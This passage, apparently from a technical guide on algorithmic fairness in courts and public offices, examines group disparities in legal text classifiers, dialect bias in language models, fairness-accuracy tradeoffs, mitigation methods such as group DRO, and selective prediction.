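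The result is zero if the mix of outcomes is the same in training and test, and about 0.09 if an even split in training becomes 70–30 in the test. It was often no higher for groups on which the classifier scored poorly than for others. Cases against US facilities had one of the highest values, 0.26, even though the classifier scored well on them.

A third possible explanation for the difference in scores is that the groups have different mixes of categories. A group may score lower if most of its cases fall into the category that the model handles worst. The share of cases in that category was similar across groups for most attributes. For two of the three attributes where it differed, the group with the larger share had the lower score.

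All three explanations fit the gap between states. Cases against the lower-scoring states made up 20% of the training data, their outcomes had changed more over time (0.28 against 0.17), and 57% of their test cases fell into the worst category, compared with 7% for Central and Eastern European states. The data can't show which of these mattered most. An office could test the first explanation by removing training cases from the better-served group until both groups have the same number. If the gap stays the same, collecting more cases from the smaller group probably won't close it.

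It also helps to compare groups within the same kind of case. Among Swiss regions, Eastern Switzerland had the best score, 73.6, and a group called "Federation" the worst, 63.9. Public law, the hardest area, accounted for about 27% of cases in the first and 42% in the second. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore scored the areas separately, and did the same for languages:

| | Public law | Criminal law |
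|---|---|---|
| Eastern Switzerland | 55.9 | 87.0 |
| Federation | 54.5 | 72.8 |
| French | 57.4 | 82.4 |
| Italian | 56.2 | 69.4 |

They concluded that the mix of cases doesn't explain the gaps, because the same groups stay behind in both areas. That holds for the direction of the gaps, but their size differs a lot between the areas. The model scores only about 1 point higher on French than on Italian in public law, but 13 points higher in criminal law. Criminal appeals are therefore the better place to start improving the model for Italian speakers.

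### The same test in 2025

Santosh and Chowdhury (2025), in *Fairness Beyond Performance*, ran the FairLex baseline again as part of a study of how far users can trust a model's confidence. They used the same data, the same division by date and the same starting models. Their learning rate and batch size, two settings that control training, were also the same, and they too averaged five runs. This table gives the difference in macro-F1 between the best and worst group in each study:

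| Groups compared | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights, respondent state | 21.5 | 6.5 |
| Human rights, applicant's gender | 6.2 (women ahead) | 3.1 (men ahead) |
| Human rights, applicant's age | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| US, type of respondent | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| US, direction of the decision | 4.6 (conservative ahead) | 2.5 (liberal ahead) |
| Switzerland, area of law | 26.5 | 25.6 |
| Switzerland, region | 9.7 | 9.7 |
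| Switzerland, language | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| China, region | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| China, defendant's gender | 0.2 (men ahead) | 0.5 (women ahead) |

The gap between states fell by 15 points, and the better-served group in the human rights data changed from women to men. An engineer who had adjusted the model to help men because of the 2022 result would have helped the group that was already better served, according to the 2025 result.

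The gap between the two groups of states narrowed in 2025 because both scores fell and the higher one fell further. The score for Central and Eastern European states fell from 70.2 to 50.3, and the score for the others fell from 48.7 to 43.8.

Neither paper explains the difference. The test cases can't be responsible, since both studies used the same ones. Random variation in training could be responsible, but it would have to be very large. For two five-run averages to differ by 15 points by chance, the gap would need to vary between single runs with a standard deviation of about 12 points. Both papers report only the averages, not this variation. An unreported difference in the code, the data processing or the calculation of the scores seems more likely. When Santosh and Chowdhury also tried a starting model without extra training on legal text, the gap between states rose only to 8.5 points.

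Mistakes in the tables could also explain some differences. The 2022 paper gives Swiss civil law 24% of the training cases and social law 20%, while the 2025 paper reverses these figures. The other statistics for civil and social law are also reversed, so one of the papers has probably swapped the names of the two areas.

The gaps changed least in the large collections with few categories. The Swiss test has 17,400 cases and two outcomes, and the Chinese test has 12,000 cases and six. None of their gaps changed by more than 2 points. The human rights test has 1,000 cases and at least ten categories, and the US test has 931 cases and 14. All of their gaps changed by more than 2.5 points. If about a fifth of the human rights test cases were against the lower-scoring states, as in the training data, that group had only about 200 cases. If we treat the scores as accuracies near 50%, the margin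 of error on the gap would be about 8 points, more than the 6.5-point gap in the 2025 study.

The finding about small groups also changed. By the same count, the smallest group did worst on six of the ten attributes in 2025, instead of four. A buyer shouldn't accept one fairness test from a vendor as proof that a small gap does or doesn't exist. The buyer should ask for the scores from every training run and have someone else repeat the test with separately written code.

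### Why ignoring race doesn't equalize errors

Rosen and Culotta tested how much their model of criminal cases relied on race, gender and age. Their data covered 2,533 cases and 19,459 proceedings in one US city. The model predicted which of 20 events, such as bond or a guilty plea, would occur at the next proceeding. They measured overall performance with micro-F1, which pools all predictions, so common events count more than rare ones.

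Removing race, gender and age from the model's inputs lowered micro-F1 by 0.0033, from 0.5715 to 0.5682. This drop is too small to distinguish from chance, because the scores varied by about 0.013 between parts of the data. Removing the clerks' notes lowered micro-F1 by 0.0380.

Rosen and Culotta also changed one detail of a case at a time, much as Hu and colleagues did with Chinese judgments. Changing a defendant's race moved the predicted probabilities by 0.0009 on average, changing their age by 0.0017, and changing their number of prior cases by 0.0032. These shifts are tiny, probably in part because most details have little effect on most of the 20 events. But race still had more than a quarter of the effect of prior cases. The model gave Black defendants a higher probability of having a public defender appointed and of having a judge find probable cause.

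As Rosen and Culotta acknowledge, these results don't show that the model performs equally well for every group. They show whether its output changes when race changes, not how often the output is wrong for each race. A model can ignore race and still be wrong more often for one race than another. For example, a model might predict release for everyone with no prior cases and detention for everyone else. Changing a defendant's race would never change its prediction. But among defendants whom the court released, perhaps 80% of those who are white and only 50% of those who are Black have no prior cases, which could happen if police patrol Black defendants' neighborhoods more heavily. The model would then wrongly predict detention for 20% of the white defendants and 50% of the Black defendants.

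Removing race from the inputs doesn't remove all information about race. The charges, prior cases and notes may differ between racial groups, and a model can still use these differences.

To compare error rates between groups, Rosen and Culotta would have to check the model's predictions for each group against what happened in court. They would also need a more typical sample. They included every case with one of the rarer outcomes, so error rates in their data may not match those in the city's courts. Some labels may also be wrong, because a program extracted the events from clerks' notes and recorded any event it missed as not having happened. If clerks in some courtrooms word their notes unusually, the model's correct predictions for defendants there may count as wrong.

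### How dialect affects judgments of a text

Outside the courts, much of the evidence on group differences concerns African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The research began with filters for abusive posts, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes the early studies. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that features of the dialect correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on that data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets of labeled tweets, and all five were more likely to label a tweet abusive if it was in the dialect.

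The labels were part of the problem. Labelers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect its author was probably using. A filter could therefore agree perfectly with the original labels and still remove harmless posts.

These comparisons used different tweets by different people, so differences in content may explain some of the gap. Researchers can avoid this by writing the same message in two dialects and asking for a judgment of each, a technique linguists first used with human listeners. Hofmann and colleagues applied it to language models in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, the models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They described African Americans in positive terms when a prompt named the group, but associated African American English with negative stereotypes. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers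 of African American English, study finds* reports that the models also convicted speakers of the dialect more often in hypothetical criminal cases. In another test, described in Science News' *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*, the researchers asked the models about someone already convicted.

Later models show a similar bias when they rate a speaker. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared 19 models on 16 rating tasks. Eighteen of the models rated speakers of African American English as more toxic, by an average of 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fourteen rated texts in the dialect as less credible, with an average difference of 0.142 across the models, which is worrying for anyone who wants to use such ratings on asylum statements. Of the 304 combinations of model and task, 121 showed a statistically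 significant difference. One of the largest came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (2025), which put the probability of imprisonment at 0.220 for speakers of African American English and 0.000 for speakers of standard English.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate prejudice against a group from prejudice against low-status speech. They took 260 sentences from tweets in African American English, which earlier researchers had paired with standard American English versions, and added versions in Nigerian Pidgin and standard Nigerian English. They measured how likely ten models were to follow each sentence with positive or negative adjectives about a tenant, neighbor or roommate. All ten associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English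 did better than standard American English for tenants, but worse as the relationship became closer. Both status and group identity therefore seem to matter. Although two native speakers checked the Nigerian versions, a language model wrote them, so they may not reflect how Nigerians write.

Bias can also depend on how an office uses the model. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and aggression. The ratings favored standard English more strongly when a model rated both versions of a tweet together than when it rated them separately, and even more strongly when the prompt named the dialects. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama, one of the three models. An office that ranks claims against each other should therefore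 test the ranking, because a test that scores one claim at a time could miss much of the bias.

A negative rating of a speaker doesn't always lead to a worse decision. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested decisions directly, using 1,000 complaints by Americans about financial companies. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, with instructions to keep the facts the same. Then GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a model called Jev chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. The largest gap between groups in how often they received money came from GPT-4o-mini, which awarded it 0.47 percentage points more often for college-educated styles than for high-school ones. Since that model awarded money in 8.6% of cases, this is a relative difference of about 5%.

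Individual complainants could still get different results for the same complaint. Depending on the model, two versions of one complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. To find out how much of this came from group style, Priest measured how far Jev's probabilities for the three remedies moved between versions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Texts compared | Average movement |
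|---|---|
| The same text twice | 0.021 |
| Two rewrites in the same group's style | 0.091 |
| Two rewrites in different groups' styles | 0.092 |

Almost all the change came from ordinary differences in wording. Without the second row, a tester could easily have mistaken the 0.092 for a group effect.

Small gaps might also mean that a model barely responds to the text. Priest checked this by changing the facts, for example by adding a documented bank error that had cost the customer money. For each model, the difference between strengthening and weakening a complaint was at least 49 times the largest style gap. Two other language models judged that 3.3% and 11.7% of the style rewrites had changed a fact that might affect the remedy, but most of the instability remained when the flagged rewrites were excluded.

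Priest's results don't contradict the dialect studies, because none of the 36 styles was African American English. The dialect studies mostly measured opinions about a speaker, whereas a benefits office needs to know whether its tool will flag a claim. None of these studies tested a tool in actual use on matched legal statements, and none covers the strongest models of late 2026. An office can run this test itself by asking speakers of a dialect to write two versions of each sample claim in that dialect and two in standard English. It should include both mildly and strongly marked dialect versions. Kondapally and colleagues' pairs came from tweets that earlier researchers had selected with 99.9% confidence that the writers used African American English, but many claimants mix a few features of their dialect with formal English when they write to an official.

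## Reducing a disparity and measuring what it costs

If an office tests a classifier and finds a gap in error rates between groups that neither the labels nor the mix of cases can explain, the developers can change the training data, the training method or the threshold for action. Any of these changes may also affect the classifier's accuracy. In published tests, accuracy has sometimes risen and sometimes fallen as the gap narrowed, and some methods have both widened the gap and lowered accuracy.

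### Why equal rates can cost accuracy

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out where the cost comes from, using decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. Let $p$ be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, given what the court knows. Let $c$ be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented, and let $d$ be 1 if the court detains the defendant and 0 if it doesn't. The average benefit of a rule is

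$$\mathbb{E}[d\,(p-c)]$$

Detaining someone with risk $p$ adds $p-c$, so the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above $c$ and nobody else, with the same threshold for every race.

Equalizing detention rates or false-positive rates usually means giving up that single threshold. Suppose a court detains Black defendants whose risk is at least 20% and white defendants whose risk is at least 10%. It will release a Black defendant with a risk of 19% and detain a white defendant with a risk of 11%. If it reversed 100 such pairs of decisions, it would detain the same number of people and prevent about eight more violent crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that the best rule that equalizes either rate sets a separate threshold for each group, so developers can't avoid this loss without improving the risk estimates.

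To see how large the tradeoff might be, they built a risk model from the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, the source of the COMPAS data that ProPublica examined. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants. "Low-risk" in the table means the person would have been released under a single threshold.

| Constraint | Low-risk share of detainees | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
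|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also harms people. Among defendants not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the constraints would probably do less harm than estimated, because the data count arrests.

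### When both can improve

This argument depends on the risk estimates staying fixed. Better estimates can both narrow a gap and reduce errors, most obviously when a classifier was trained on little good data from one group. For example, a classifier trained on very few urgent messages by second-language writers may give most of their messages middling scores, so few reach the threshold. More examples of such messages would help it identify the urgent ones, and results for other writers would not have to get worse.

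Something similar happens with US property taxes. Counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value, but many assessors have sparse data, which pulls their estimates toward the local average. They tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too large a share of the tax. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties. By one measure, assessments in 98% of the counties were unfair in this way.

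They first compared a simple model, which used three characteristics of each home, with a model that used every characteristic available. Accuracy and fairness both changed clearly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. They then added Census data about neighborhoods, such as income and education, to the assessments that counties actually use. Both measures changed clearly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those. In the other 1,381 counties, the added data did not clearly change both measures, so in most counties it made little difference.

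The study is good evidence that a government can be far from the fairness-accuracy frontier. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models. An office that already has a well-trained text classifier may have less room to improve. The measure of fairness also matters, because a perfectly accurate assessment would be perfectly fair by Smith and colleagues' measure but not necessarily by others, such as demographic parity.

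Accuracy gains can go mostly to a group that already benefits from the errors. In Cook County, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their property tax assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for owners who, as a group, were already paying too little tax.

A third possibility is that several models are about equally accurate but have different gaps in error rates between groups. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, found that adding information about defendants' neighborhoods barely improved predictions of reoffending in Broward County but substantially widened the gaps in false-positive rates by race and economic status. A court could leave that information out and lose almost no accuracy.

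Choosing between existing models isn't always enough. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, trained many models to help Johnson County, Kansas, choose people for mental health outreach before they ended up back in jail. All of the models had substantial racial disparities. The program could reach 500 people, and the researchers set a separate threshold for each racial group so that those 500 would include the same share of at-risk people from each group. On later data, the selected models reached at-risk white people at 1.4 to 2 times the rate for Black people without the adjustment, and at about the same rate with it.

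They repeated the test on housing inspections in San Jose, school dropouts in El Salvador and fundraising requests by US teachers. In all four settings, precision changed by no more than one percentage point.

This result and the Broward County results disagree less than the two papers' titles suggest. Both studies used group thresholds and seem to contradict each other, but part of the difference is in how they express the loss. Suppose a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of the 700 it releases go on to commit a violent crime. (The 70 is an assumption.) A 9% increase in that number means about six more offenders among those released and six fewer among those detained, which lowers precision by only two points. Losing one point of precision on the El Salvador list of 10,000 students means that 100 more students who would have dropped out don't get help.

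### How the methods work

FairLex (Chalkidis et al.) compares standard training with five alternatives. All of them use the loss, a number that is higher when the model gives the right label a lower probability. In the formulas below, $L_{\text{average}}$ is the average loss over all cases and $L_g$ the average loss in group $g$.

The simplest alternative is balanced sampling, which puts the same number of cases from each group into every small batch the model learns from. Italian cases make up 5% of the Swiss training data but would make up a third of each batch. But the model sees the same few Italian cases again and again, and may memorize them.

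Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) also gives more weight to whichever groups the model currently handles worst. After each batch it updates the weight $w_g$ of every group and then minimizes the weighted loss:

$$w_g \leftarrow \frac{w_g\,e^{L_g}}{\sum_h w_h\,e^{L_h}}, \qquad \text{loss}=\sum_g w_g L_g$$

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9. After one update, the second group's weight is 0.62. If the losses stay the same, it is 0.73 after the next update, and it keeps growing until the model improves on that group.

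A variance penalty (called V-REx in FairLex) adds a charge for differences between groups:

$$\text{loss}=L_{\text{average}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_G)$$

Developers choose $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty. If a model has losses of 0.4 and 0.9 in two equally large groups, the average is 0.65 and the variance is 0.0625. A model with a loss of 0.9 in both groups is worse for the first group and no better for the second, but its variance is zero, so its penalized loss is lower when $\lambda$ is above 4. Developers can also use a related method, invariant risk minimization, to find features of the text that support the same predictions in every group.

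Adversarial removal tries to erase information about the group. A second classifier, the adversary, receives the numbers into which the main model has turned a document, and learns to guess the group from them. The main model is trained on the label as usual, but its loss falls when the adversary does badly:

$$\text{loss}=L_{\text{average}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{adversary}}$$

If this works, the model still predicts the label, but the group can no longer be inferred from the model's internal numbers. In law, the label and the group can be hard to separate, as when an asylum claim rests on the applicant's sexuality.

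Group thresholds change the score at which a model triggers an action for each group, without changing the trained model. The office therefore needs to know each person's group when it uses the tool, not just during training, and the law may forbid it to use that information. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, developed a version that can handle several fairness measures at once. For each group, they plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. They then choose a point for each group so that the measures differ by no more than a set tolerance and accuracy falls as little as possible. On COMPAS and a dataset about income, the method approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision with a small loss of accuracy. The impossibility proofs rule out meeting such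 measures exactly at the same time, but all of them can be met approximately if the tolerance is loose enough. Reaching the chosen point can require picking at random between two thresholds, so two people from the same group with the same score might get different results, which a court would find hard to explain to the person who got the worse one.

### Three outcomes on court data

Chalkidis and colleagues' results include one clear success and two kinds of failure. The scores are macro-F1, and the spread is their standard deviation across groups.

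| Groups | Training | Average | Lowest group | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss appeals by language | Standard | 67.8 | 65.0 | 2.1 |
| | Group DRO | 70.5 | 69.9 | 0.6 |
| Swiss appeals by area of law | Standard | 69.4 | 56.9 | 9.6 |
| | Group DRO | 57.5 | 52.6 | 5.6 |
| US Supreme Court opinions by direction of decision | Standard | 78.1 | 76.6 | 1.6 |
| | Adversarial removal | 41.0 | 40.3 | 0.8 |

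Group DRO by language raised the scores for Italian and German cases, which had been about 65 and 68 with standard training. Every language now scored at least 69.9. French cases had scored 70.6 with standard training, so any drop was at most 0.7 points.

Applying the same method by area of law reduced the spread by making results worse. The lowest score fell by 4.3 points and the average by 11.9. Criminal appeals had scored 83.4 before, but given the new average and spread, no area can have scored above about 67 afterwards. A likely reason is that group DRO can't distinguish between a group that needs more training and one whose cases are hard to predict. If public-law outcomes can't be predicted well from the facts, the method will keep adding weight to public law, making results worse in the other areas with little improvement in public law.

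Adversarial removal halved the spread on US opinions, but it left the model nearly useless at sorting them by subject. Whether a decision counts as liberal or conservative depends partly on its subject, so removing information about that direction may also have removed much of the information about the subject. The tradeoff was especially poor because the original spread was only 1.6 points.

These three cases are extremes. The next table counts results over all ten attributes that Chalkidis and colleagues tested, always compared with standard training:

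| Method | Spread narrowed | Lowest group score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Group DRO | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Variance penalty | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Adversarial removal | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The methods narrowed the spread in 27 of 50 comparisons, but in 13 of those the lowest group score also fell. Some of the changes are only a tenth of a point and could easily be due to chance. Chalkidis and colleagues concluded that no method was reliably better than the others, and that standard training did about as well or better. They think the methods did worse than in earlier research because real court data are unbalanced in both groups and outcomes, and both change over time.

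### When a smaller gap helps nobody

Levelling down means shrinking a gap by making results worse for some groups without making them better for any. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods encourage it. They imagine a cancer screening tool that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can change some uncertain "low risk" results for Black patients to "high risk", which finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. When any further change would cause too many false alarms, the developers could still close the rest of the gap by changing uncertain results for white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This would leave more cancers undetected among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

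Equalizing error rates can worsen results for the better-served group because a rule such as "equal false-negative rates" doesn't set the level of the rate. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies the rule, and accuracy falls least when the results that change are the uncertain ones in both groups. Raising the worse-served group all the way to the other group's level would require changing results about which the model is more confident, which would reduce accuracy further.

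The benefits office's tool for finding urgent messages shows how misleading the usual scores can be. The office could raise the threshold for first-language writers or lower it for second-language writers. (The figures for both options are invented.)

| | Current tool | Raise first-language threshold | Lower second-language threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-language urgent messages found, of 90 | 76 | 36 | 76 |
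| Second-language urgent messages found, of 10 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| False alarms | 90 | 37 | 110 |
| Gap in false-negative rate | 44 points | 0 points | 4 points |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 90.3% | 87.4% |

Raising the first-language threshold eliminates the gap and increases accuracy, because fewer than half of the flags it removes were correct. But it also leaves 40 more people in danger unflagged and helps nobody. The other option does worse on both the gap and accuracy, but it flags four more people in danger and gives staff 20 more messages to read.

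Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore recommend setting a minimum rate that every group must reach. The office could require the tool to find at least 80% of urgent messages in each group. The current tool falls below that minimum for second-language writers, and levelling down would leave both groups below it. Lowering the threshold for second-language writers would let the tool meet the minimum for both groups.

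They also ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that results improved for the worse-off group and deteriorated for the better-off one. This alone doesn't prove that the deterioration was needless. If the office's staff could read only 170 flagged messages, flagging more from second-language writers would mean flagging fewer from the rest, so one group could gain only if the other lost. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that aren't needed to help the worse-off group.

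Some egalitarians reply that inequality is bad in itself, even if removing it benefits nobody. The philosopher Larry Temkin has defended such a view, but he treats equality as only one value among several. Someone who agrees with him can accept that the office shouldn't abandon 40 people in danger and still hold that the gap is bad. A more practical reply is that a state should sometimes withhold a service until it works for everyone. If a court delays a tool that works in German until it also works in Italian, German speakers go without it for a while, but the court has a strong reason to get the tool working in Italian.

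The egalitarian case is stronger when the people affected compete with each other. If a search tool finds useful precedents for landlords more often than for tenants, making it worse for landlords helps the tenants they sue. But people who send urgent messages about having no food aren't competing with each other, at least while staff can read every flagged message, so Mittelstadt and colleagues seem right about tools that flag such messages.

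### Two studies of the human rights court

El Kacemi and colleagues tried to reduce bias by changing how a model represents words. They relied on a theory from psychology, the stereotype content model, which holds that people judge social groups mainly by warmth and competence. During training, they added a penalty based on 38 pairs of opposite words related to these two qualities:

$$\text{penalty}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(a,b)+0.5\bigr)$$

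Here $a$ and $b$ are the lists of numbers that stand for the two words, $n$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $\cos(a,b)$ measures their similarity from −1 to 1. The penalty pushes the words apart until their similarity is −0.5 or lower. The model then predicted which Convention articles applicants alleged a state had violated. The table gives averages over five training runs, with all figures multiplied by 100:

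| | Standard | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 67.0 | 65.6 |
| Gap in positive predictions, gender | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| Gap in positive predictions, ethnicity | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| Equalized odds gap, gender | 21.6 | 19.3 |
| Equalized odds gap, ethnicity | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Change in output when only the top 5% of words remain | 12.8 | 17.0 |

Fairness did not improve consistently, or by anything close to the five points that the researchers had set as meaningful. They also found no reliable loss of accuracy, but macro-F1 fell in four of the five runs, and a simple calculation from the five differences does not rule out a true loss of more than three points. In the other run it rose by 1.4 points, so a team that had trained the model only once might have reported an improvement.

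The last row measures how faithful the explanations are to the model. A program called SHAP estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. If its list of top words is faithful, hiding all the other words should barely change the output. The output changed more with the penalty in all five runs.

To test whether warmth and competence mattered, El Kacemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with shuffled pairs, matching each word with a random partner instead of its opposite. Accuracy and fairness again stayed about the same, and the explanation measure again got worse, from 12.3 to 16.2. The explanation measure therefore got worse because words were forced apart, whatever they meant. Another control used pairs such as "man" and "woman", and it didn't reduce the gender gap either.

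The gender results are weaker evidence than they look. They compare texts with and without gendered words, not women and men. The researchers' keywords also split the test cases unevenly, with 931 in one group and 69 in the other. The ethnicity groups were less uneven, at 136 and 864.

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, had tested other methods on the same court. They used an easier task, with 4,500 cases that each involved one of five articles, and compared cases against Eastern European states with cases against all others:

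| Method | Eastern European | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| Repeating cases from the smaller group | 83.5 | 81.8 |
| Group DRO | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| Penalty on very high or low scores | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Less weight on cases where success is easy to predict | 84.1 | 83.6 |

Standard training had a gap of 0.2 points, and every method widened it, but the last two methods improved the scores of both groups. The penalty on extreme scores gave both groups their best results, which a comparison of gaps alone would miss. Neither method requires knowing anyone's group, which makes them easier to use. However, the penalty changes the model's confidence scores, which matters if an office uses them to decide which cases a person should review.

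The test set has 500 cases, probably about 100 of them in the smaller group, so differences of three points could be due to chance. The gap under standard training was also tiny, while in FairLex the gap between similar groups of states was more than 16 points. Brandl and colleagues kept only cases with a single label and five well-represented articles, which may have removed much of the disparity before training.

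The quality of explanations hardly changed in their experiments. Standard training scored 77.4 and the fairness methods scored between 77.0 and 78.8, where higher is better. Neither study found that fairness and the quality of explanations improve together, so an auditor checking whether a model has become fairer has to measure fairness directly.

Brandl and colleagues also sorted biographies by medical occupation. In one experiment, they removed all male nurses and female surgeons from the training data. Standard training, group DRO and the two methods that don't use group information then scored 0 on male nurses. Giving more weight to a group can't help if the training data has no examples of it. Replacing names, pronouns and titles with neutral ones raised the score to 61.5. On the original data, however, the same replacement widened the gap between men and women from 2.0 to 4.2 points.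 The researchers didn't try replacement on the human rights cases, because places and organizations mentioned throughout the text can reveal the state.

### Setting the balance in advance

With most of these methods, developers choose a penalty strength, train the model and then find out how it balances fairness and accuracy. In *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aimed to let users choose the balance first. The user sets the desired ratio of the loss for unfairness to the loss for wrong labels. A ratio of 2 to 1 accepts more unfairness in return for accuracy, and 1 to 3 accepts more wrong labels in return for fairness.

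Training has two stages. The first reduces whichever loss is too high for the chosen ratio, until the ratio is nearly right. The second looks for changes to the model that reduce both losses, or at least don't increase either, while keeping the ratio. A small batch may contain nobody from a small group, so the method averages the direction of change over recent batches. It also ignores parameters with very small values, which mostly add noise.

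Du and colleagues write that they aim to provide trade-offs "within the legal domain", but they tested the method on toxic online comments and on biographies sorted by occupation, not on court texts. The comments are at least close to content moderation. Disparity in the table is the sum of the groups' differences from the overall true-positive and false-positive rates:

| Ratio of unfairness to error | Comments: accuracy | Comments: disparity | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: disparity |
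|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 73.2 | 7.9 | 88.0 | 7.9 |
| 1 to 1 | 72.1 | 3.5 | 85.3 | 7.8 |
| 1 to 3 | 69.8 | 2.6 | 75.8 | 4.3 |

Setting the control for more fairness generally produces it, but the accuracy lost varies a great deal. On the comments, moving from the first ratio to the second removed more than half of the disparity and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the biographies, the same move lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and barely reduced the disparity, and the fairest setting lowered accuracy by 12 points.

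Being able to choose a balance doesn't guarantee a good model. Du and colleagues' main measure of quality, the hypervolume, is the area of possible results that a set of models improves on. Their method scored 0.73 on the comments, compared with 0.72 for the best rival, and 0.54 on the biographies, compared with 0.53. But a rival called MGDA, which can't follow a chosen ratio, reached 90.5% accuracy on the biographies with a disparity of 7.2, which is both more accurate and less unequal than the new method at its 1 to 1 setting. An office that used only the new method could wrongly assume that its settings gave the best available trade-offs between accuracy and disparity.

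### Drawing a frontier before choosing

To draw a frontier, an office trains models with several methods and strengths, more than once each, and scores them all on the same cases. It puts accuracy on one axis and fairness on the other, then crosses out every model that another model beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The choice of fairness measure can completely change which models survive, as FairLex's results for Swiss areas of law show:

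| Training | Average | Spread | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 9.6 | 56.9 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 67.8 | 9.5 | 55.8 |
| Balanced sampling | 67.1 | 9.3 | 55.5 |
| Variance penalty | 66.6 | 8.9 | 56.0 |
| Adversarial removal | 65.6 | 12.4 | 50.0 |
| Group DRO | 57.5 | 5.6 | 52.6 |

If fairness means a small spread between groups, all the models except adversarial removal are on the frontier, five of the six, and the office appears to face difficult choices between accuracy and fairness. Standard training beats every other model if fairness instead means a high score for the worst-served group, so the office doesn't have to trade one for the other. An office that plotted only the spread might give up 12 points of average performance for a model that serves every area of law badly. It should plot the lowest group score, or the rate of the most harmful error in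 each group, and keep the spread as a secondary check.

Small differences on the plot may be due to chance. Macro-F1 varied by about 1.3 points across El Kacemi and colleagues' standard runs. If the Swiss models varied as much, the three methods that scored between 66.6 and 67.8 could easily change order in a new set of runs. The office should treat such models as tied and prefer the one that is simplest to run and explain.

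It should also state how each remaining choice would affect people. An official can learn little from "a loss of 1.6 points of accuracy", which in the benefits example meant 20 more messages to read and four more people in danger found quickly. The official responsible for the service can judge whether the extra reading is worthwhile, and should probably do so before seeing which option the developers prefer.

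The model that looks best among 50 will look best partly by luck, so the office needs to test it again on cases not used in the comparison. If no model on the plot is acceptable, the office can collect better data and redraw the frontier, or avoid using the tool on the cases it handles badly.

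## Deciding which cases a person should review

An office can accept its classifier's high-confidence outputs and send the remaining cases to a person, a method called selective prediction. This usually reduces errors without changing the model. But it protects a group only if the model's confidence tends to be low when it misclassifies that group's cases, and only if the reviewers do better than the model on the cases they receive.

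### Confidence, threshold and coverage

For a yes-or-no task, the usual measure of confidence is the score of the answer the model picks. The Swiss model that wrongly predicted "dismissal" in the employer's appeal did so with a confidence of 0.71. At a threshold of 0.75, it would have abstained and a person would have read the file. Two figures describe any such threshold:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{cases kept}}{\text{all cases}}\qquad\text{selective risk}=\frac{\text{errors among cases kept}}{\text{cases kept}}$$

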